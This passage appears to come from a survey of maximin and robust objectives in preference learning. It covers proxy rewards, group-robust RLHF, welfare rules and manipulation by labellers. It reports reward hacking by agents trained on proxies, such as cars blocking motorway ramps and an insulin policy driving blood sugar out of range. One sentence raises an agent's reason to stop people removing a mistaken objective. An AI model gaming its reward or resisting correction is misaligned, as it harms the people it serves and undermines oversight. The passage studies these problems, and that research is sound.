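Pessimism doesn't help in the opposite case, where a good response appears in few comparisons and loses them by chance. In one such example, training with POWER makes an initially optimal model worse by more than 0.2. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore added *dynamic labels*, which shrink the updates from rarely compared pairs so that the model keeps its original ranking of those responses.

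They tested both versions on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, using two sets of training data. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, in per cent, after a correction for length:

| Data and starting model | Before | DPO | DPO+SFT | SimPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base model | 8.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
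| HelpSteer2, chat model | 33.4 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| Zephyr, base model | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| Zephyr, chat model | 33.4 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is a standard method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The full method had the best result in every row, but the other columns make it doubtful that maximin was the main reason. DPO+SFT, which comes from a very similar maximin problem with a KL penalty, beat plain DPO in only one row. SimPO doesn't optimise for the worst case but, like POWER, corrects for response length, and it came within a point of POWER in two rows. The length correction may therefore explain much of POWER's advantage.

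### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

The sets described so far come from a penalty or from a model's fit to comparisons, but many proxies come from neither. For example, an engineer who wants shorter commutes might reward a few self-driving cars for raising the average speed of traffic. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But in a simulator, cars that optimised average speed blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind them waited.

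*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true one over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

The correlation, *ρ*, also defines an admissible set, which contains every reward function that has that correlation with the proxy. To find the worst of them, rescale all rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's visits. Each admitted reward function is then

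***ρ* × proxy + √(1 − *ρ*²) × remainder**

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy but otherwise unknown. If a new policy raises the proxy by *g*, it gains *ρg* from the first part. What it can lose on the remainder depends on how far its occupancy measure has moved. The *chi-squared divergence*, *χ*², measures this by averaging (new share of visits / reference share) over the new policy's visits and subtracting 1. Of this total, *g*² is movement in the proxy's own direction. Nature can turn all the rest against the agent, so

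**guaranteed gain = *ρg* − √(1 − *ρ*²) × √(*χ*² − *g*²)**

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derived this formula in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 at a chi-squared divergence of 1.25, but only 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4 at a divergence of 5.

The earlier bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is (*g* − √((1 − *ρ*²)*χ*²)) / *ρ*, which gives 0.41 and −0.43 in the same two cases. The newer bound is tighter, but both cross zero when *g*² equals (1 − *ρ*²)*χ*². The same policies are therefore certain to beat the reference policy under either bound, and only the guaranteed margin differs.

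The formula also shows how optimisation uses up the guarantee. Suppose a chatbot writes *n* responses and submits the one with the highest proxy reward. If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution and the correlation is 0.8, the results are:

| Responses to choose from | Proxy gain | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
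| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.25 | −1.93 |

In the worst case, the true reward rises with the proxy over the ordinary range and then falls steeply at the very top.

This set allows rewards to fall much further below the proxy than the KL penalty's set does. A reward function with a standard deviation of 1 can still give a very low reward to an outcome that the reference policy rarely produces. At a correlation of 0.8, an outcome with a reference probability of one in a million can have a reward about 600 standard deviations below its proxy reward. If the reference policy never produces an outcome, the correlation puts no limit on how low that outcome's reward can be.

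### Penalising visits instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which subtracts a multiple of √*χ*² from the proxy reward. One difference from the usual KL penalty is that chi-squared penalises the new policy much more heavily for often doing what the reference policy rarely does. If the reference policy takes an action in some state once in a million steps and the new policy does so 1% of the time, this adds 100 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.09 to the KL divergence.

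Second, ORPO compares the states the policies reach, while the usual penalty compares the actions they choose in each state. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy reward favours spending less on insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at every step, so each choice looks normal, and still drive blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

They tested penalties on this simulator, the traffic simulator and three other tasks. In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy for a larger one. In the last, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs:

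| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

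Without a penalty, every agent hacked its reward. Penalising visits to states instead of actions made a large difference in the blood sugar and tomato tasks. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that writes a single response, because it has no later states to visit. The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited scored −10.24, better than either chi-squared penalty on visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a real developer could not do.

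### Training against every correlated reward

ORPO maximises a lower bound. Liu and colleagues maximise the exact worst case, using their formula as the training objective. To estimate the chi-squared divergence, both methods train a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the new policy's visits from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO had trained its discriminator too little, so they also tested a version with more training. The true rewards were:

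| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |

Maximin beat the reference policy on all five tasks, but the original ORPO earned more on three. In the chatbot task, an ensemble of reward models reached only 16.12. The worst-case scores, in standard deviations, look very different:

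| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Blood sugar | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 0 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

Maximin has the best score of the trained policies on every task except tomatoes. The reference policy's zeros in the first column follow from the formula, because an unchanged policy has no proxy gain and no divergence. Zero is the best score in every row, so by the method's own criterion the best choice was always to leave the reference policy unchanged. The maximin policies did earn higher true reward than the reference policy, but that improvement doesn't follow from their guarantees.

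The scores also show how implausible the worst cases are, a common problem with wide admissible sets. In the traffic environment, ORPO's policy scored 19,600 standard deviations below the reference policy under the worst-case reward, but 17 standard deviations above it under the true reward.

These scores exclude any trajectory containing a state-action pair that the reference policy never visited, because the worst-case reward for such pairs has no lower limit. The exclusion probably favours ORPO in the traffic task, where its policy spent about 0.04% of its time on unseen pairs and the maximin policy spent none. In the tomato task, maximin scored lower than ORPO with the better discriminator, but Liu and colleagues argue that maximin is more robust because it spent less time on unseen pairs (0.001% against 0.003%). By their figures, this outweighs its lower score only if the worst reward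 for an unseen pair is below about −13,500 standard deviations. In the pandemic and blood-sugar tasks, the discriminator detected no unseen pairs, which Liu and colleagues think may only mean that it missed them.

### Choosing the correlation

Liu and colleagues did not know the true correlation either, so they trained policies at a range of assumed values. In three tasks they kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for blood sugar. They then used the same score to show that maximin is more robust, which gave maximin an advantage on that measure. ORPO had an advantage on true reward, because its settings were chosen for it. For tomatoes they used 0.4, although the policy trained at that value ranked seventh of nine on the reported worst-case score. It had the highest true reward and spent the least time in unseen places.

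The choice of assumed correlation matters a great deal. Across nine assumed correlations in each of four tasks, the maximin policy earned more true reward than the reference policy in only 13 of 36 cases. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the other 23 were reward hacking. In the tomato task, the maximin policy's true reward was 8.24 at an assumed correlation of 0.4 but 0.16 at 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. ORPO did about as well over the matching settings, beating the reference policy in 15 cases, though these settings covered a narrower range of penalties than a normal ORPO search would.

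Liu and colleagues attribute the failures at low correlations to too much caution, but a likelier cause is that training did not find the exact solution, perhaps because the discriminator's estimates were poor. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that was only too cautious would stay close to the reference policy and earn about the same reward. If the assumed correlation is no higher than the true one, an exact solution can't do worse than the reference policy.

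A developer who can measure the true reward in some cases could estimate the correlation instead. With 100 independent cases and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end reduces the guarantee in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.37. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimising the largest regret across possible correlations, but have not tested this approach.

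Liu and colleagues also tested a smaller set, for the two tasks in which the reward is a weighted sum of several known features. The candidate rewards in this set differ only in their weights, which can't be negative. Training against it produced policies with positive guarantees, 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic, so maximin did guarantee an improvement on the reference policy over this set. The true rewards were also higher than under the general method, at −675 and −9.90. But the guarantees assume that the proxy's features are the right ones. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst case with the true reward's features, which include commuting time and the political cost of lockdowns, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

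## Serving the worst-off group of people, 2023–2026

When the candidate objectives belong to different groups of users, as with the two neighbours earlier, all the objectives are right, and maximin protects whichever group is worst served.

Some objections to maximin are weaker when the candidate objectives represent groups of people. An improbable reward function is almost certainly wrong, but the members of a small group exist, so the question becomes how much the group's size should count. Randomising also works better for groups, because a chatbot that tosses a coin between two groups' favourite answers will give each group its favourite about half the time over many conversations.

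Developers still have to measure the groups' satisfaction on a common scale, and adding a group can still lower the best guarantee but never raise it. But developers can now avoid some of the conflict between groups by having a chatbot give different people different answers.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Rawls expected people who did not know their own place in society to put the worst-off first, while Harsanyi thought they should maximise the average. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested which principle people would choose for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people in the UK for five online studies and analysed responses from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

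Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense, and earned a bonus for every tree. An AI assistant would add to the group's harvest, either by collecting as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or by collecting trees for the most disadvantaged participants. Some participants chose between these two principles before they learned which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards.

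| Study | Recruited | Set-up | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written descriptions and bar charts | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with an avatar | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" only | No significant effect |

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing to help the worst-off with and without the veil, so a value above 1 means the veil made this choice more likely. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary of the research, reports that almost three quarters of people behind the veil made this choice, compared with less than half of those who knew which field was theirs.

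Chance decided who got which field, so a participant behind the veil who wanted the highest expected bonus should have told the assistant to collect as many trees as possible. Most gave up some expected money, though not much, since the harvesting bonus was at most £1.50. Fairness seems to explain this better than fear of a bad field. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk for only 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they made for other reasons. The effect also appeared in study 4, where there was nobody else to be fair to, and it disappeared in study 5, which left out the word "disadvantaged".

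The choice to help the worst-off was fairly stable when people made it behind the veil. After the game, participants imagined another round in a new field. Weidinger and colleagues looked at those whose original principle had helped them but would now help somebody else. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%.

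However, participants could choose between only two principles. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer let students also choose the highest average with a guaranteed floor, most groups chose it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles next.

### What one reward does to a minority

Suppose members of a minority prefer a short answer to a long one 90% of the time, and everyone else does 20% of the time. If the minority supplies half of the comparisons, short answers win 55% overall, 35 points below the minority's rate. If it supplies a tenth, they win 27%, 63 points below. The gap equals the 70-point difference between the groups multiplied by the share of comparisons that come from everyone else.

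Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this gap in choices into a gap in rewards. If a reward is a weighted sum of features whose overall size is at most *D*, then

**distance between the pooled weights and the group's own ≥ distinctness × (1 − group's share) / (4*D*)**

With two groups, distinctness is the largest difference between their choice probabilities, or 0.7 here. With more groups, it is how much further this group is from some other group than any third group is from that same group. Chakraborty and colleagues then derive a minimum for the group's regret, which is its loss compared with a model trained for it alone. This minimum increases as the group becomes smaller or more distinct.

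They call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward. But part of the problem affects any single policy, including one selected by maximin. If two groups have different best policies, no one policy can be best for both.

### Training for the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single reward model with several, and has three steps:

1. **Sort the annotators.** Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, retrain each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeat until the groups settle. This is a form of *expectation-maximisation*.
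2. **Find the worst-served group.** Calculate the expected reward of the current language model under each group's reward model, and take the lowest.
3. **Update the language model.** Adjust it to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, then return to step 2.

In the first step, an annotator's three choices might have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under one model and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 under another. The three choices together have a probability of 0.336 under the first model and 0.06 under the second, so the annotator joins the first model's group. This works only if each annotator makes several choices, and the developer has to decide the number of groups in advance.

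The second step compares scores from separately trained Bradley–Terry models, which have no common zero point, so a group whose model scores everything high might never count as the worst-served. Measuring each group's gain over the reference policy would solve this. The unit is less arbitrary than the zero point, because a reward difference of 1 always means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response. But the size of a difference depends on how consistently people choose as well as how much they care. If one group's annotators hurry and often click the wrong answer, its rewards will be close together and its gains will look small, so training will favour that group.

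### Short reviews and simulated users

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model, which had to continue film reviews. A majority, with 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and a minority wanted short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that training on a pooled reward can neglect a minority needlessly. It doesn't show how the method handles a real conflict between groups, because a review can easily be both positive and short.

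The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with prompts that gave each group different preferences. As the ratio of majority to minority users went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 0.704 to 0.42. Most of the drop had occurred by 2:1, where accuracy was 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy on the majority's preferences rose from 0.668 to 0.716.

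The next table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original Tulu2-7B. The first figure in each pair is for the group that is the majority at 10:1.

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

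MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups in every dataset, but its advantage over a single reward trained on balanced data was usually small. That comparison is fairer because Chakraborty and colleagues clustered users who were evenly split between the two groups. Much of the gap between the first and last rows might disappear if developers balanced the data. The evaluation also used only 50 prompts. If each prompt is an independent trial, the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points, nearly as large as the biggest advantage over balanced data. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the answers, so the results are weak evidence of whether real people would be more satisfied.

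### Giving more weight to groups with high losses

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the language model directly on comparisons, as DPO does, without separate reward models. They put a description of the group in the prompt. The algorithm gives a group more weight in later updates when the model predicts its preferences badly, and it corrects for the amount of data from each group. Although the groups compete for weight in training, the model can learn a different answer for each one because it sees the group description.

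Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each training pair labelled a country's most popular answer as preferred over another answer picked at random. Over five runs, the method reduced the highest loss and raised the lowest accuracy among the countries, mainly by giving more weight to two countries whose answers the model had predicted poorly from the start. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

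A group can have a high loss even when the model serves it well. If a group splits evenly between two answers, even a perfect prediction has a log loss of 0.69, whereas a group that agrees 90% of the time has a minimum loss of 0.33. The algorithm could keep giving weight to the first group after the model has nothing left to learn about it. Minimising the largest regret instead, as Savage proposed, would avoid this.

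### Four welfare rules on one case

Suppose three groups of equal size share a common scale of satisfaction, and a developer has four policies to choose from:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6.67 | 90 | 1 |
| Q | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.00 | 168 | 3 |
| R | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.67 | 144 | 4 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 100 | 4 |

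Average welfare selects P. *Nash welfare*, the product of the groups' values, selects Q. Doubling one group's value offsets halving another's, so a change that takes away most of a group's value can lower Nash welfare even if that group had little to begin with. R and S tie under maximin. *Lexicographic maximin*, or leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest values, then the third-lowest. It selects S, although group 1 gets four points less under S than under R and group 2 gets only one point more.

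The rules also need different things from the common scale:

| Rule | Original values | Group 3 times 10 | Group 3 plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | P | R | P |
| Nash welfare | Q | Q | P |
| Maximin | R or S | P | Q |
| Leximin | S | P | Q |

Nash welfare needs a zero for each group. Unlike average welfare, it doesn't need a common unit, because changing one group's unit multiplies every product by the same factor and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Leximin and maximin need both a zero and a common unit, so they are the hardest of the four to apply when a developer has only a set of comparisons.

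### What comparisons leave out

A pooled reward follows none of these rules. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, it ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this ranking tends to favour compromises over polarising responses, so a pooled reward can sometimes protect a minority.

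Whether a compromise wins can depend on which alternatives happen to be sampled. Suppose 60% of users rank A first, compromise C second and B third, while the other 40% have the opposite order. A beats each alternative 60% of the time, and C beats its alternatives 50% of the time on average, so A wins. Now add D, a near-copy of C that everyone likes slightly less. C beats D every time, which raises C's average to 67%, above A's 60%, even though nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed.

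Comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 40% of users value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while the other 60% value X at 0 and Y at 0.2. Each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a chance of preferring X equal to

**1 / (1 + exp(−*b* × (value of X − value of Y)))**

where *b* measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. With *b* at 10, the first group almost always picks X, and the second picks Y 88% of the time. Y wins 53% of all comparisons, even though X has an average value of 0.4 and Y only 0.12. But the result would be the same if everyone valued X at 0 and Y at about 0.011, in which case Y would be the better answer. If each person makes only one comparison, no algorithm can tell these populations apart.

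The developer is again unsure which objective is right, this time because the average itself is unknown. A lottery that gives X 41% of the time achieves the best available average divided by 1.7 in both populations, and no other lottery has a better worst case. This ratio is the lottery's *distortion*. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion of a training method as the ratio in the worst possible population, with values between 0 and 1. They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

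**(*b*/2) × (1 + exp(−*b*)) / (1 − exp(−*b*))**

This is 1.08 when *b* is 1 and 5.0 when *b* is 10. A larger *b* is worse because people then choose their favourite almost every time, even when they prefer it only slightly.

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound by looking for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average. It is unrelated to Nash welfare despite the name. RLHF, the usual method, does worse. For large *b*, its distortion is at least about *b*, and it can grow exponentially once the policy has to stay close to a reference policy.

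These guarantees concern the average user. If there are only two answers and 60% of comparisons favour Y, Nash learning without a reference policy gives everyone Y every time, including the people who strongly dislike it.

### Who draws the groups

A model can match a population's overall preference rate exactly and still be wrong about every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. One group prefers option A 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the model swaps the two rates. Its overall rate of 50% is correct, so a developer who doesn't check the groups separately won't notice that the prediction for each is off by 60 percentage points.

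Dividing people into smaller groups reveals more of these errors but leaves less data on each group. Maximin is especially sensitive to this because it depends on the lowest figure. Suppose a developer divides users into 20 groups and asks 25 people in each whether they are satisfied. Even if the true rate is 60% in every group, the lowest measured rate will be about 42% on average. Training would then favour whichever group had an unlucky sample. At the extreme, each person is a separate group, and one comparison per person gives almost no information about who is worst off.

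One advantage of maximin here is that splitting a group into two halves with identical preferences doesn't change which option is chosen, because maximin satisfies Milnor's column duplication axiom.

No way of grouping the people who gave feedback helps those who never gave any. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled labels from an unrepresentative set of contractors do not represent society's preferences. Some researchers therefore work on the earlier question of whose feedback to collect, as in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026).

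### Large losses for many people

Harsanyi's objection to the difference principle is strongest when the worst-off group is tiny. Suppose group 3 in the example contains 1% of users and the other two groups split the rest. Moving from P to S raises group 3 from 1 to 4 but lowers the average across all users from 9.4 to 5.0. Maximin ranks S above P regardless of the size of each group.

Developers can relax the worst-case rule in several ways. Ramesh and colleagues describe a parameter that trades worst-group performance against the average, but they don't specify how to set it. Developers can also maximise the average while requiring a score of at least 3 for every group, which selects Q.

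One way to make group size count is CVaR, which here would be the average satisfaction of the worst-served tenth of users. If group 3 has 1% of users, the other nine tenths of that tail come from better-served groups, and CVaR selects P. It selects Q if group 3 has 6%, and it matches maximin once group 3 has 10%. A minority's influence then grows with its size up to a limit, which avoids both Harsanyi's extreme case and the neglect that a plain average allows.

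### A separate answer for each group

Many of these sacrifices are unnecessary if a chatbot has some information about its users. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider two equally large groups that favour different answers, each valuing its favourite at 1 and the other answer at 0. Using the same lottery over the two answers for everyone gives an average value of one half, while giving each group its favourite gives an average of 1.

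Overlapping groups make this harder, because a user may be a woman, a parent and a coffee expert at once but can receive only one answer. With six groups, learning separately for each combination could involve 64 learning problems. The algorithm from Brodkey and colleagues keeps one lottery per group. It gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups and updates them all after each comparison. Its distortion approaches the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population, and does so for every group at once. This guarantee applies to each group a standard based on the best single lottery for its own members, whereas maximin protects only the lowest value. The amount of data the algorithm needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

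Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. With the algorithm, the worst-served of six overlapping groups had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, better than either method that treated everyone alike, because those methods raised average satisfaction at the expense of several groups. In a second test, which used AI-generated ratings of six answers to a question, including two that were factually wrong, random choice had a distortion of 1.74, compared with 1.07 for the algorithm.

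These results depend partly on which groups the researchers examined, and they picked the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample. The chatbot must also know which groups a user belongs to. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may respond to a group label by exaggerating differences that the group's members don't report.

A single model can sometimes satisfy everyone, and developers may be able to tell in advance when it will. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how often two objectives favoured different responses. In one human-rated dataset, helpfulness and correctness differed on 3% of pairs, and training improved both at every weighting. Helpfulness and brevity differed on 77%, and no weighting improved both. This measure failed to predict the result on a dataset with AI ratings, where the objectives differed on fewer than 20% of pairs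 but training never improved both. The trained models had become long-winded and repetitive, which distorted their scores.

Giving different groups separate answers doesn't work when everyone has to share one decision. A chatbot can explain a plan for car-free streets differently to drivers and to pedestrians, but when an AI system helps a city decide whether to close a street, the decision applies to both groups.

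## Manipulating a worst-case target

A worst-case target can go wrong in three ways even when the agent optimises it perfectly. First, people can misreport how badly off they would be. If a city let an AI system decide what to do about the street by protecting whoever would be worst off, every resident would have a reason to seem worse off than they are. Second, someone can get an extreme objective into the admissible set. Third, the agent itself may have a reason to stop people from removing a mistaken objective.

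### Pretending to be badly off

Suppose two people have to share one of three options:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2, truth | Person 2, lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 2 |

If both people tell the truth, maximin selects the second option, which gives each of them 4. If person 2 lies, the first two options appear to leave person 2 with nothing, so maximin selects the third. Person 2 gains 1 and person 1 loses 2.

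People can also manipulate sums and averages by lying. For example, person 2 could claim that the third option is worth 100. But the way to influence an average is to claim strong preferences, whereas the way to influence maximin is to claim to be unhappy with everything except one's favourite.

Rescaling each person's reports to run from 0 to 1 defeats this lie. The second option scores 0.67 for person 1 and, if person 2 is honest, 0.75 for person 2. If lotteries are allowed, the rule achieves the best guarantee by choosing the second option with probability 12/13 and the first otherwise. By person 2's true values, this lottery has an expected value of 3.77. If person 2 lies, the rule instead chooses the first or third option with equal probability, which lowers that expected value to 3.

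A milder lie still works. Person 2 can admit that the first option is their worst and the third their best, but place the second lower than it belongs:

| Reported position of the second option | Person 1's true expected value | Person 2's true expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (the truth) | 4.08 | 3.77 |
| 0.6 | 3.88 | 4.06 |
| 0.4 | 3.58 | 4.21 |
| 0.3 | 3.50 | 3.00 |

Below one third, the rule drops the second option and goes back to the coin toss. A liar who doesn't know person 1's values therefore risks going too far.

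Some lies can benefit even people who know nothing about the others. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) studies rules for dividing items among people, with each person's values adding up to 1. A rule is *obviously manipulable* if some lie has a better best case or a better worst case than honesty, over everything the others might report. The paper proves that every rule that maximises the lowest value any person receives is obviously manipulable, even with three people and four items.

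### Labellers who steer a chatbot

MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a language model for its worst-served group, has the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves this with two labellers and two answers. Labeller 1 cares only about one feature of an answer, and labeller 2 cares equally about that feature and a second one. Answer A is worth 0.5 to each labeller. Answer B has more of the first feature and none of the second, so it is worth 0.75 to labeller 1 and 0.375 to labeller 2.

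Maximin selects A. But if labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A appears to be worth 0 to them and maximin selects B. (A model that could randomise would mix the two answers, and labeller 1 would still get about 0.64.) The example assumes the method learns the reported rewards perfectly and omits the usual KL penalty. It shows the method isn't strategyproof, but not how much a real labeller could gain.

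The paper's most alarming result concerns another method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of the average reward. Suppose ten labellers value answer A at 1 each, while an eleventh values B at 0.01 and A at 0. B also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to value that feature enough to make B worth just over 10 to them, the method selects B, and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01. One lying labeller can destroy almost all the value in this way, provided the honest labellers' preferences are mild compared with the strongest the method allows.

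Kleine Buening and colleagues don't prove this for maximin. Overstating the value of B would not help a liar under maximin, but understating values can do similar damage if nothing restricts the reports. Suppose A is worth 99 to the liar and 100 to everyone else, while B is worth 100 to the liar and 1 to everyone else. If the liar reports 0 for A and 1 for B, maximin selects B. The liar gains 1 and everyone else loses 99.

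### The price of a strategyproof rule

A developer could insist on a strategyproof rule, under which nobody gains by lying, but such rules can be very wasteful. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always selects one particular voter's favourite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to RLHF by turning each voter's ranking into a reward function. The voter's favourite response is worth 1, their second choice just under 1, and everything else about 0. A strategyproof training method then gives a strategyproof voting rule, so either one voter is a dictator who always decides the outcome, or at most two of the responses can ever win.

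Suppose there are ten labellers. The dictator ranks X first and Y second, while the other nine rank Y first and X last. X has a total value of 1, whereas Y has almost 10. With *k* labellers, the rule can therefore achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average. A rule limited to two responses does no better, because everyone might agree that some third response is best.

Randomising doesn't help much either. Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules of these two kinds. If every labeller has a different favourite but they all share a second choice, a randomly drawn dictator will never select that second choice, even though it is worth almost 1 to everybody.

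These results are about average welfare. The loss is worse by the maximin standard, because the dictator chooses X, which leaves nine people with nothing, when Y would have given everyone almost 1.

### Medians

The theorem applies when people might rank the options in any order. If their preferences have more structure, a strategyproof rule can do better. Suppose three people live at points 0, 2 and 10 along a street, and each wants a new library as close as possible. To minimise the longest walk, the city should build it at 5, the midpoint of the two extremes. But if the person at 0 claims to live at −10, the midpoint moves to 0, where they actually live.

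Building at the median address, which is 2, removes the incentive to misreport. The person at 0 is already to the left of the median, so reporting an address further left won't move it. The survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) explains that with the median, the longest walk is at most twice as long as it needs to be, and that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee better.

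A lottery can reduce the factor to 1.5. It picks each of the two extreme addresses with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the person at 0 claims to live at −4, the midpoint moves 2 closer to them, but the leftmost site moves 4 further away. The leftmost site is half as likely to be picked as the midpoint, so the person's expected distance doesn't change.

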